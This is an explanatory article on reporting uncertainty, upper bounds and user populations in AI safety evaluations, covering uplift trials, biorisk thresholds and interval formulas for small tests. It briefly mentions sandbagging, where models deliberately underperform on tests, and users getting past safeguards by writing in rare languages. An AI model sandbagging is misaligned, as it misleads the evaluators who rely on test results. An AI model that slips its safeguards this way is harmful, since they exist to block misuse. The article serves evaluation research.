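# Reporting uncertainty, upper bounds and population differences in AI safety evaluations

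## What it means to report a bound for a population

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause harm or help a person cause it. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers all run these evaluations. Some measure dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge useful for making biological weapons, and others measure behaviour, such as how often a model complies with a harmful request. Developers publish the results in a model report (also called a system card or model card), often with one number per test. Reporting a bound for a population means stating how large the danger could plausibly be when a specified group of people uses the model under specified conditions.

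Suppose a developer reports that its model, Model M, scored 82% on a weapons-knowledge test. A reader cannot tell how precise that score is. If the test had 50 questions, 41 correct answers fit a true rate from about 69% to 90%; if it had 500, the range narrows to about 78% to 85%. The reader also cannot tell for whom the result holds. A trained chemist might phrase the questions better than the testers did, while a beginner might not recognise a wrong answer. The report omits the deployment context too, meaning the conditions in which people use the model. The developer may have tested Model M with its safeguards on or off, with or without web search, in English only or in several languages. Language alone can matter because users can sometimes get past a model's safeguards by writing in a language that was rare in its training data (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety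 Report 2026*, 2026).

The 82% also leaves out how much worse the true figure could be, and release decisions often depend on that. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. To rule something out, a developer needs to know the top of the range, not just a single score from the middle.

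### The basic terms

Before computing a range, an evaluator has to decide which quantity the evaluation is meant to estimate (statisticians call this the estimand). The 82% could be an estimate of accuracy on a fixed set of questions or of accuracy across a broader population of similar questions, a distinction the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes, as the trade outlet Executive Gov reported. If only those 50 questions matter, the main uncertainty is whether Model M would answer them the same way on another run. The range of 69% to 90% applies to the broader population. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the agency's guidance in February 2026, warns that benchmark reports may conflate different notions of performance and misstate their uncertainty.

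The table defines the main terms. Its figures are all invented, and the ranges for the test score assume 50 questions.

| Term | Meaning | Example for Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | A single best guess at the quantity of interest | 82% of questions correct |
| Confidence interval | A range from a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95% | 69% to 90% |
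| Credible interval | A range that holds the true value with a stated probability, given a statistical model and prior assumptions | 69% to 90%, if every rate was equally plausible beforehand |
| One-sided upper bound | A value that the true quantity is unlikely to exceed, at a stated confidence and under stated assumptions | 89%, at 95% confidence |
| Uplift | The change in what people can do with a model compared with the resources they would otherwise use | 30% of novices complete a planning task with Model M and 15% with a search engine, an uplift of 15 percentage points |
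| Elicitation | The prompting, tools, fine-tuning (extra training) and computing effort used to draw out a model's full ability in a test | Testers allow web search and ten attempts per question |
| Exposure | How much contact, and of what kind, a person has with an AI system | Two hours of companionship chat a day for six months |
| Dose-response relationship | The curve that says how harm changes as exposure or assistance increases | 1% of users become dependent at ten minutes a day, 9% at four hours |

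The upper bound of 89% sits slightly below the top of the confidence interval because a one-sided bound puts the whole 5% allowance for error on the high side. (Both come from Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions.)

The confidence interval and the credible interval in the table agree to the nearest point, which makes it easy to make the common mistake of interpreting them the same way. The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the procedure. If evaluators repeated the study endlessly, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. As *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* explains, this does not mean that a particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it. A credible interval does support that reading, but it depends on prior assumptions, which can change it substantially. Suppose an evaluator counts an earlier model's results, 30 correct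 answers out of 50, fully as evidence about Model M. The credible interval becomes about 61% to 79%, which excludes the observed 82%. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* shows that the two kinds of interval can disagree markedly, and warns against assuming that one can stand in for the other.

Some companies' safety policies set their tolerance for risk in terms of marginal risk, which is similar to uplift. Bengio and colleagues describe marginal risk as the extent to which a new model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Both marginal risk and uplift require a comparison. Model M's score of 82% has none, so it cannot measure uplift, since a person with a good library might have scored 80%.

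### Why a passed test sets a floor

A model that completes a task has shown that it can do at least that much. A failure is harder to interpret. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. Testers observe only performance, so when a model fails, it may lack the competence or they may have prompted it badly.

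*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. Its main example is a test of finding and exploiting buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo first succeeded on 5% of the cases. Another team then built new scaffolding (the software and tools around a model), and the same model succeeded on 71% at the first attempt and on 100% with several attempts. The original 5% result gave no sign that this improvement was possible, and testers have no known method for determining when they have drawn out a model's full capability.

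Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this argument mathematically. They place danger on a single scale and use the highest level that any test detects as their estimate. If y is the system's true level and k is the sensitivity of the tests, held constant here for simplicity, the probability that the estimate is x or lower is exp(−k(y − x)). If the true level is 6 on a scale of 10 and k = 0.5, there is a 37% chance that the tests detect nothing above level 4, and the estimate is 1.9 levels too low on average. With k = 2, that chance drops to about 2% and the average shortfall to half a level. The estimate is never too high, because they assume that a system always fails tests set above its true level. An evaluator who knew k could correct for the shortfall, but Bova et al. concede that quantifying the estimator's distribution accurately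 will usually be hard.

Real tests can overstate a model's capability, so even the lower bound needs care. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that test questions often leak into training data, and that developers can optimise for any task precise enough to go into a benchmark. A model may also find the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut. Model M's 82% shows that it can answer questions like these, but concluding that it has usable weapons knowledge requires a further inference. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should state the theory of capability behind any such inference.

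The phrase "upper bound" causes confusion. Kapoor and colleagues use it for best-case performance, which is what an AI agent can accomplish with ample resources and some human help over incidental obstacles. In their trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store for about $1,000, with one avoidable human intervention. Statistically, this result is a lower bound on what agents can do, since a better-equipped team might get further. A single success also shows that the task is feasible, but it is little evidence of how often an agent would manage it.

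An upper bound in the statistical sense depends on three assumptions that can't be checked from the score alone. The test tasks must represent the real ones well. The testers must have drawn out at least as much ability from the model as the people of concern could. And the model must not have underperformed on purpose, a behaviour called sandbagging that researchers have observed in experiments.

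Naming a population makes the assumption about elicitation easier to defend. Barnett and Thiergart allow that, for misuse by people, evaluators need to consider only the abilities people can draw out of a model, not everything latent in it. A team with fine-tuning access and a version of the model without safety training may well outdo an amateur, so it can argue for an upper bound on what amateurs could achieve. The same team may not match a state. If the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) are public or stolen, attackers have roughly the same access as the testers, and the argument weakens even for less expert groups. Barnett and Thiergart still think current evaluations are very likely to miss important threats. Their objection is even stronger for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester found.

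### Three sources of uncertainty

The range of 69% to 90% for Model M accounts only for sampling uncertainty, because another 50 questions of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different score. Using more questions reduces this uncertainty, and standard formulas give its size.

A test setup that misses ability is a separate problem, and adding more questions does not fix it. Suppose the developer gives Model M web search and it now answers 48 of the 50 questions correctly. The new score is 96%, above the top of the earlier interval. The earlier interval was calculated correctly, but it described Model M without web search. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, treats a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation as a claim about one testing configuration. Missed ability usually makes a score too low, so correcting for it mostly means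 raising the estimate.

The people tested may also differ from the people of concern. If the novices in the uplift example were university students, their 15-point result may not apply to a group with laboratory training. Such a group might gain less, because it already knows much of what the model offers, or more, because it can act on the advice. Test results can also fail to carry over when the conditions of use differ. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

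The error bars that developers report usually account only for sampling error. In a large test, that may be the smallest of the three uncertainties, so a narrow interval can make a result look far more certain than it is.

### The Red Book and risk assessment

Regulators of chemicals and radiation faced a version of this problem decades ago. By the 1970s, new methods could detect substances at parts per billion, and scientists had begun to suspect harm at doses once thought safe. According to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay that compares the two fields, US agencies produced very different risk estimates from the same studies because they used different statistical assumptions and extrapolation methods. Congress ordered a review, which led to the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), now usually called the Red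 Book.

The Red Book divides risk assessment into four steps. In hazard identification, assessors determine whether a substance causes a particular health effect. In dose-response assessment, they determine how the probability of that effect changes with the size of the exposure. In exposure assessment, they determine how much exposure people have, before or after controls. Risk characterisation then describes the nature and often the size of the risk to people, with its uncertainty. Model M's 82% belongs to hazard identification because it suggests that the model could contribute to harm. To characterise the risk, an assessor would still need to know how much more harm follows from more assistance, how many people would seek that assistance, and what kind of people they are.

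Dose-response assessment is difficult even for chemicals. *The NRC Risk Assessment Paradigm*, an explainer from the US Environmental Protection Agency, splits it into analysing the doses for which data exist and extrapolating to lower ones. Ozone and carbon monoxide may have enough human data at everyday levels to make extrapolation unnecessary. For most toxic air pollutants, the data come from much higher exposures, so assessors have to assume the shape of the curve at lower doses. Radiation regulators have argued for decades over whether any dose is harmless.

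The Red Book also calls for a clear conceptual distinction between risk assessment and risk management, which is the weighing of policy options to choose a regulatory action. But the National Research Council committee rejected moving assessment into a separate organisation. It saw no clear advantage in any one administrative structure, and it expected a split to make assessors slower to respond to regulators' needs. The committee recognised that assessors use judgement to choose among possible inferences when data are lacking, and it wanted them to state the basis of each choice in writing.

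For an AI evaluation, the confidence level and the assumptions about elicitation are choices of this kind and should be reported with the bound. Whether a bound of 89% is acceptable is a decision about risk that someone should make openly. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* argues that AI developers blur these choices with the decision about risk, so that when a company declares a model fit for release, outsiders often cannot tell how much its choice of test determined the answer in advance. The essay also acknowledges that the comparison with radiation has limits, because the physics of radiation is stable, whereas a small change to an AI model can alter its safety.

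### Model cards and reporting by group

The practice of reporting AI results by population comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018). Researchers had discovered that commercial face-recognition systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, but only after companies had put the systems into use. The paper proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record of its intended uses and its performance for different groups of people, types of equipment and environments. The idea had precedents outside computing. Car-safety testers introduced crash dummies with typical female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration began to require clinical trial results by age, race and gender.

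Mitchell and colleagues also asked for results on combinations of groups. They cite a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid claimed that General Motors discriminated against Black women. The judges rejected the claim because the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired were white secretaries and the Black people were men in its factories, so neither total showed that Black women were excluded. Splitting results this finely leaves less data for each group, and the paper stresses confidence intervals for the split figures. Its sample card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, gives 95% intervals by age and gender. The program wrongly labelled older men as smiling much more often than it did other groups.

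The paper asks developers to test on the population they expect and also on people who might be harder for the model, and to list the relevant groups missing from their data. Both requests apply directly to safety testing, but "group" means something different there. The groups in the smile detector's card are the people the program judges, whereas the groups in a weapons evaluation are the people who might use the model, and those at risk may never use it.

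## Choosing the people and the deployment the result is about

An evaluator should decide before testing which of a model's possible users the result will describe. Suppose a developer runs a trial of Model M and finds that engineers gained 2 percentage points from using it and biology graduates gained 28. If the developer has not yet defined "novice", it can define novices as engineers and report the 2-point gain.

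A vague quantity of interest for Model M would be "how much the model helps novices with biological weapons". A complete one takes a paragraph:

> The population is adults in the United States who have a bachelor's degree in science, engineering or mathematics and no laboratory biology experience. The quantity is the share of them who would write a weapons-acquisition plan that passes a fixed expert rubric after two days with Model M and a web browser, minus the share who would do so with the browser alone. Model M runs with its safeguards removed, and participants work alone and in English.

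With the invented figures from the table of terms, 30% and 15%, the answer is 15 percentage points. Almost any clause could change it.

Measured uplift depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. In the planning trials described in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic gave that group only basic internet resources. Another evaluator might give it last year's AI model. If 27% of novices could finish the planning task with the older model, Model M's uplift would be 3 points instead of 15. Both figures are correct, but the larger one measures how far AI has changed what novices can do, and the smaller one measures what this release adds. A developer that reports only the smaller figure can release five models in a row, each adding 3 points, without ever reporting the total increase of 15 points.

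The same model can also be deployed in different ways, so its name isn't enough to identify the deployment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model that the company released in two forms with different levels of safeguards. In October 2026, OpenAI similarly released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development with the same weights as its main model, GPT-6 Astra. In one test of biological-risk knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and Astra refused 29.2%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). OpenAI gives GPT-Rosalind-6 only to approved organisations, which must show a legitimate purpose in the life sciences, so the access rules also determine who the users are. A bound for novices would apply to few of the permitted users, though it would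 matter again if someone stole a login.

Differences in tool access cause errors that are harder to notice. On the day of that release, OpenAI lowered a biology score in Astra's model report from 61.6% to 59.2%. According to Infobae, the original figure came from a run with web search, while the other models in the comparison had run without it. The difference is small, but until the correction, readers were comparing models tested under different conditions.

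Time is easy to leave out because every study has to stop somewhere. Anthropic gave its participants up to two days, but a real plot could take months. Uplift at six months might be smaller if people with only a browser eventually catch up, or larger if the model helps most with the later, harder steps, and a two-day trial can't show which.

### The people developers already name

Developers' safety policies already name populations, because a misuse threshold has to refer to some group of people. OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the policy, reproduces its definition of the High level. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices ("anyone with a basic relevant technical background") that enables them to create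 known threats.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective 8 July) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its model reports. CB-1 concerns known weapons and "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)". CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise mean recruiting "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". In the footnotes, the example of a well-resourced team is a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top universities, and the example of a small number of specialists is a number in the hundreds.

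| Level | Who uses the model | Compared with | Whom a tester might recruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (OpenAI) | Anyone with basic relevant technical training | Tools available in 2021 | Biology students, laboratory technicians |
| CB-1 (Anthropic) | People with, for example, a science or engineering degree, alone or in groups | Not specified in the threshold | Graduates in any science, including computing |
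| CB-2 (Anthropic) | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | A handful of research groups |

High and CB-1 cover different groups, although people often call both "novice" thresholds. A software engineer who last studied biology at school fits the example in CB-1 but arguably falls outside High because they have no *relevant* training. A laboratory technician without a degree might fit High but not CB-1. Two developers could therefore each run a careful trial and report novice uplift from samples of almost entirely different kinds of people.

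CB-2 raises a different difficulty because each observation is a team. Ten teams of six scientists would give a developer ten observations, not sixty, since the members of a team succeed or fail together. Ten is very few for estimating a success rate, and most evaluation budgets are too small to recruit even ten teams that could plausibly spend millions of dollars.

Naming the people also leaves open what share of them the model has to help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. If one novice in 10,000 could build a weapon with Model M's help, a country with ten million such novices would contain 1,000 people newly able to do it, but a trial that gave Model M to 150 novices would have only about a 1.5% chance of including even one of them. A threshold therefore has to specify both the population and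 the share of it that the model must help before a trial can test it.

These definitions also change. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". CB-2 later referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", until version 3.3 of the policy, in May 2026, introduced the language about replacing specialists. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, part of a public record of changes to companies' terms, notes that Anthropic considers this a clarification, not a substantive change. Even so, an evaluator using the old wording might have tested how much a model speeds up a team of experts, whereas the new wording requires testing whether the team could do without the member with the rarest expertise. A model could pass one test and fail the other, so CB-2 findings from before and after the change may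 not be comparable. OpenAI's definitions may also change, since the company was rewriting its framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

None of these thresholds fully defines a quantity of interest. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The evaluator therefore has to fill in the missing details, and two evaluators may do so differently.

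### Stand-ins for people nobody can recruit

Evaluators cannot recruit a random sample of terrorists, because few would volunteer and a researcher who found some would have to report them to the police. Testing children or people in a mental-health crisis is ethically difficult, because exposing them to a possibly harmful model could cause the harm the study is meant to measure. Evaluators therefore test other people in place of these groups, or run evaluations without human participants.

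Anthropic's planning trials use willing participants in place of attackers. The results apply to attackers only if the participants use the model roughly as an attacker would, and Anthropic calls the trials imperfect proxies. It says they leave out, among other things, skills that are hard to put into words, access to materials, and the attacker's persistence. It isn't obvious whether the resulting estimates are too low or too high. A committed attacker would keep going long after a participant had stopped, which would make the estimate too low, but may also be working in secret, under stress and with no colleague to ask, which would make it too high.

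Formal training is also only one of the traits that could matter, and evaluators do not yet understand well which others do. Skill at using the model is probably one of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes getting the most scientific help out of a model as difficult and error-prone, even for expert researchers with extensive experience of language models. Two biology graduates with identical degrees might therefore get very different amounts of help from a model, and a study that recruited by degree alone would not show why. Readers can at least check who took part if the developer describes the participants. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to describe the sample behind any human baseline and how they recruited it. They note that some model reports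 claim a score above the human average without making clear how expert the humans were.

The stand-ins for CB-2 are further removed. Claude Opus 5 did not go beyond Anthropic's strongest model, so Anthropic ran only automated tests on it, without trials with human participants. One of these tests compares the model's results with people's. Since 2018, Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, has given 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology a puzzle about RNA sequences. They had two to three hours to work out from scored examples which other sequences would score well, and then to design better ones. Anthropic treats a model's result as notable if its average score beats the group's 75th percentile, and Claude Opus 5's did.

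But these 57 people represent the specialists whom the model might replace, not the model's users, and nobody in the test represented the well-resourced team. Anthropic calls the puzzle an early indicator that is necessary but not sufficient. Three hours of sequence design covers little of what a weapons specialist would do. Job candidates who reached Dyno are also a selected group, so the 75th percentile might differ among another company's candidates.

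Anthropic also tested AI models without people, having them plan and run a 24-hour protein-design project with a budget of $10,000. Claude Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Claude Opus 5 made two attempts. One produced 17 unranked designs, and the other produced nothing and went silent for its last eight hours. Anthropic gives this as one reason for judging Claude Opus 5 less dangerous than Claude Mythos 5. The result is fair evidence about a model working alone, but CB-2 concerns a team using a model. A team of recent PhDs would probably notice eight hours of silence and restart the model, so the test may understate what the teams covered by CB-2 could achieve.

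Evaluators can also replace users with written prompts. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons that covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to suicide and self-harm. Contractors wrote its 12,000 official prompts, 1,000 for each hazard, to represent two kinds of malicious or vulnerable user. The "naive" user asks for harmful material outright, while the "knowledgeable" user knows a little about AI safety and might claim to be a safety researcher. Ghosh and colleagues state that neither represents an expert adversary who refines complex attacks in response to the model's replies, so a good grade supports no claim about such a person. The first version also tests only single exchanges in US English, so it cannot detect harm that builds up over a long conversation, as may happen when someone in crisis talks to a chatbot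 for weeks.

The suppliers had to spread their prompts evenly across the two personas, which amounts to assuming that naive and knowledgeable users make these requests equally often. Suppose Model M responds harmfully to 1% of naive prompts and 9% of knowledgeable ones, for an overall rate of 5% on an even split. If 95% of the real users with such requests were naive, the rate would be 1.4%, and if 95% were knowledgeable, it would be 8.6%. An even split is sensible when nobody knows the true mix, but the 5% then describes the test set rather than real use. To check realism, 15 volunteers each looked at 30 to 50 prompts, but they could judge only whether a request sounded plausible, not how often real people make it.

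### Novices or experts

Evaluators who can fund only one large trial must choose who takes part, and people who work on biological risk disagree about whether to prioritize novices or experts.

The argument for testing novices is that they far outnumber experts. A country might have 300 million people with no advanced training in biology and 200,000 with a PhD in it. If one person in a million in either group would commit mass murder given the means, the country would have, on average, 300 dangerous novices and 0.2 dangerous experts. A model would then have to raise an expert's chance of success by 1,500 times as much as a novice's for the two groups to add equally to the danger. For example, a gain of 0.02 percentage points for novices would match a gain of 30 percentage points for experts. Many experts may also gain little, since some already know how to do the dangerous work.

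Developers have largely focused on non-experts. When OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its coming models might reach High capability, it said it was worried about "novice uplift", which Fortune (2025) explained as people with limited scientific knowledge becoming able to make dangerous weapons. Anthropic also chose to focus on non-experts after consulting biodefence specialists, though it acknowledged that there are other routes to harm.

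The argument for studying experts first is that models may help them sooner than they help novices. An expert knows what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. Often a single failed procedure or missing technique is holding the expert up, and a model can help with that long before it can guide a beginner through the whole process. By the time novices succeed in a trial, experts may have been benefiting for several generations of models. A company that waits for novice uplift before adding safeguards would then add them late.

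They also dispute the assumption that intent is equally rare in both groups. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology. US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a senior army biodefence researcher. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but they make it hard to treat the number of dangerous experts as practically zero. An expert's attack would also probably kill more people than a novice's.

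Both arguments can be right, because they apply at different stages. While novices gain nothing from a model, multiplying their gain by 300 still gives zero, and any added danger comes from experts. Once novices gain even slightly, they may account for most of the added danger because there are so many of them. An expert trial therefore gives better early warning, while a novice trial is a better guide to the size of the danger later on. A low upper bound on novices' gain should never be used in place of a bound on experts' gain.

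Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Claude Opus 5 crosses CB-1, but treats the model as if it did and applies the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI likewise rates GPT-Rosalind-6 as High in biology, according to Infobae. Because both companies already treat the novice thresholds as crossed, as a precaution, another novice trial would now help them less in deciding whether those safeguards should be on. For Anthropic's models, the open question is now CB-2, which concerns well-resourced teams, and trials with people have hardly begun to cover such teams. People with a bachelor's degree in biology who are very good at using AI fall in between, and neither side's argument describes them well. They far outnumber PhDs, are far better prepared than the general public, and could turn out to gain the most.

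### A common list or a population for each threat

No standard list of populations exists, so each developer decides which population its result describes. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to explain which threat an evaluation is relevant to and which safeguards were active during testing, but their standard covers how developers report evaluations, not how they design them.

If every developer reported results for the same short list of populations, such as science graduates with no laboratory experience and small teams of PhD biologists, readers could compare models from different companies and follow one company's models over time. Developers would also find it harder to pick a population that makes their results look better. The US rule on reporting clinical trials by group is a precedent.

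That precedent doesn't transfer well to AI, though. Every patient has an age, and it can affect the response to almost any drug. The traits that matter for AI misuse depend on the threat. A novice in biology may be an expert programmer, so a single category of "novice" would mean different things in a biology test and a hacking test. For a companionship chatbot, the important groups are probably children and people in distress, and laboratory training is irrelevant. Some thresholds don't specify a human population. OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity, as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, depends on whether a model can automate attacks or the discovery of exploitable flaws, and doesn't mention who runs the model.

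Choosing the population for each threat individually avoids these mismatches, but it also gives the developer back the freedom that a common list was meant to remove. The rewording of CB-2 shows how easily a population can change from one model to the next.

A workable compromise would be to standardise how developers describe their user groups, rather than the groups themselves. For every result, a developer would state the users' training in the relevant field, their skill with AI models, their money and team size, their age range where it matters, and how they access the model. The developer would fix these details for each threat before testing and explain any later change. It could also report results for one or two populations that all developers use, so that some results can be compared across developers. This would make trials more expensive, and the shared populations would still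 be a poor fit for some threats.

Somebody would also have to choose the shared groups. Governments are the natural candidates because, as Anthropic points out, they know more than companies about the plans and intentions of threat actors. But much of that knowledge is secret, so a published list might leave out the groups that governments fear most.

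## Putting an interval or an upper bound on a test score

An evaluator who has settled the population and the deployment must then estimate how far the score might be from the true value. Suppose the developer of Model M replaces its weapons-knowledge test with a harder one. Specialists have to write and check every question, so the new test has only 33, and Model M answers 27 correctly. The score is still 82%, but there is less evidence for it.

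### The standard error

A confidence interval is usually built from the standard error, which measures how much a score would vary if the developer repeated the test with new questions of the same kind. For answers marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share correct and n is the number of questions. Model M's is √(0.82 × 0.18/33), or 6.7 percentage points. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell-shaped normal curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 82% plus or minus 13 points, or about 69% to 95%.

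In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends that developers report the standard error and the number of questions with every score. The width of a confidence interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so a developer needs four times as many questions to halve it.

The formula is unreliable for small tests. If Model M had answered all 33 questions correctly, its standard error would be zero and the interval would run from 100% to 100%, even though a model that sometimes makes mistakes could also get all 33 right. With 30 correct answers, the top of the interval would be 101%.

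Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, simulated 80,000 test results with 3 to 100 questions each. They drew the true accuracies at random between 0% and 100% and counted how often the intervals contained the true value. At 100 questions, the normal formula's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time.

That is an average over all accuracies, and the formula does worse when failures are rare, as they often are in safety tests. If a model misbehaves in 2% of runs, about 13% of 100-run tests will contain no misbehaviour. For each of those tests, the formula gives an interval containing only 0%, which excludes the true rate.

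### Intervals for small tests

Wilson's method fixes most of this. The normal formula calculates the standard error from the observed score, which may be misleading. Wilson's method instead calculates a standard error for each possible true rate, and keeps the rates that are within 1.96 of their own standard errors from the observed score. For 27 out of 33, this gives an interval from about 66% to 91%.

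The Clopper-Pearson method uses exact probabilities instead of a normal curve. Its 95% interval includes every true rate for which the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one and the probability of a score at least as low are both 2.5% or more. These intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time but are usually wider than necessary.

If a Bayesian evaluator starts by treating every rate as equally plausible, then 27 right answers and 6 wrong ones give the distribution Beta(28, 7), whose parameters are the two counts plus one. The middle 95% of this distribution is the 95% credible interval.

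| Method | 27 of 33 correct | 33 of 33 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | 69% to 95% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 66% to 91% | 90% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 65% to 93% | 89% to 100% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally plausible | 65% to 91% | 90% to 99.9% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's method or the Bayesian one. The last three rows differ by a point or two, so the choice among them rarely matters much, but it does matter to avoid the first row.

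An interval can change the conclusion drawn from a test score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model fixes errors in 108 laboratory protocols. Astra scored 45% when OpenAI counted refusals as successes, below the company's warning threshold of 54%. If that score is equivalent to 49 correct out of 108, the 95% Wilson interval is 36% to 55%, which includes the threshold. A one-sided 95% upper bound by the same method is 53%, which just excludes it. A developer should therefore choose between the interval and the upper bound before seeing the result. The threshold is also uncertain, because it is the 80th-percentile score of only 19 scientists.

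### Related questions and repeated answers

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent, and test questions often aren't. A reading test may ask 15 questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get many of them wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for this situation. To calculate one, the evaluator takes each pair of questions in the same group and multiplies their differences from the average score. The evaluator then adds up the products, counting each pair twice, divides by n², adds the square of the ordinary standard error, and takes the square root. If a model tends to get both questions in a pair right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the clustered standard error is larger than the ordinary one.

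The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was three times the ordinary one. It was nearly twice as large on a set of maths problems translated into several languages, but only 10% larger on a third test.

Suppose Model M's 33 questions come from 11 laboratory scenarios with three questions each. In the extreme case, Model M gets all three questions right in nine scenarios and all three wrong in the other two. The score is still 27 out of 33, but the developer has only 11 independent results. Wilson's interval for 9 out of 11 is 52% to 95%, compared with 66% to 91% for 33 independent questions.

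Most tests fall between these extremes. A common way to estimate the equivalent number of independent questions is to divide the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of questions per group and r is the correlation between answers in the same group. With a correlation of 0.5, the 33 questions count as about 16.5 independent ones, and the interval is about 58% to 94%.

The clustered formula still relies on the normal curve, and Bowyer and colleagues found that it also gives poor coverage when there is little data. They propose a Bayesian model in which each group has its own accuracy, varying around the overall accuracy the evaluator wants to estimate.

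Asking each question several times creates the same problem. If Model M answers each question ten times and gets 82% of the 330 answers right, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of 78% to 86%. That interval is too narrow because the test still has only 33 questions. The correct procedure is to average the ten answers to each question and calculate the standard error from the 33 averages.

Asking a model each question more than once reduces the standard error of its score, but only to a limit. Miller gives an example where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from which questions happened to be in the test.

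Miller also warns against reducing the noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. This changes the behaviour under test and can make the score less precise. In one of his examples, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At zero temperature, the model always answers a question correctly if that chance was above one half and always incorrectly otherwise. This triples the variance due to the choice of questions, and sampling more answers to each question cannot reduce that variance.

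Testing two models on the same questions helps a developer compare them. Suppose the previous version of Model M answered 21 of the 33 questions correctly, and Model M answers those 21 and six more correctly. If the developer treats the two scores as unrelated, the normal formula gives a gain of 18 points with an interval from −3 to +39. Comparing the models question by question gives an interval from +5 to +31. Both intervals are rough with so few questions, but only the second accounts for Model M never doing worse on any question.

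### These questions or all questions like them

The calculation also depends on whether the interval is for accuracy on a fixed set of questions or on all similar questions. NIST's guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalised accuracy. The intervals given so far for Model M are for generalised accuracy, which safety evaluators usually need because an attacker is unlikely to ask those particular 33 questions.

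Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy need different interval formulas. NIST reports that an interval based on the spread of the scores divided by √n is valid for generalised accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can also differ clearly on the benchmark's fixed questions without differing clearly on the wider population of questions.

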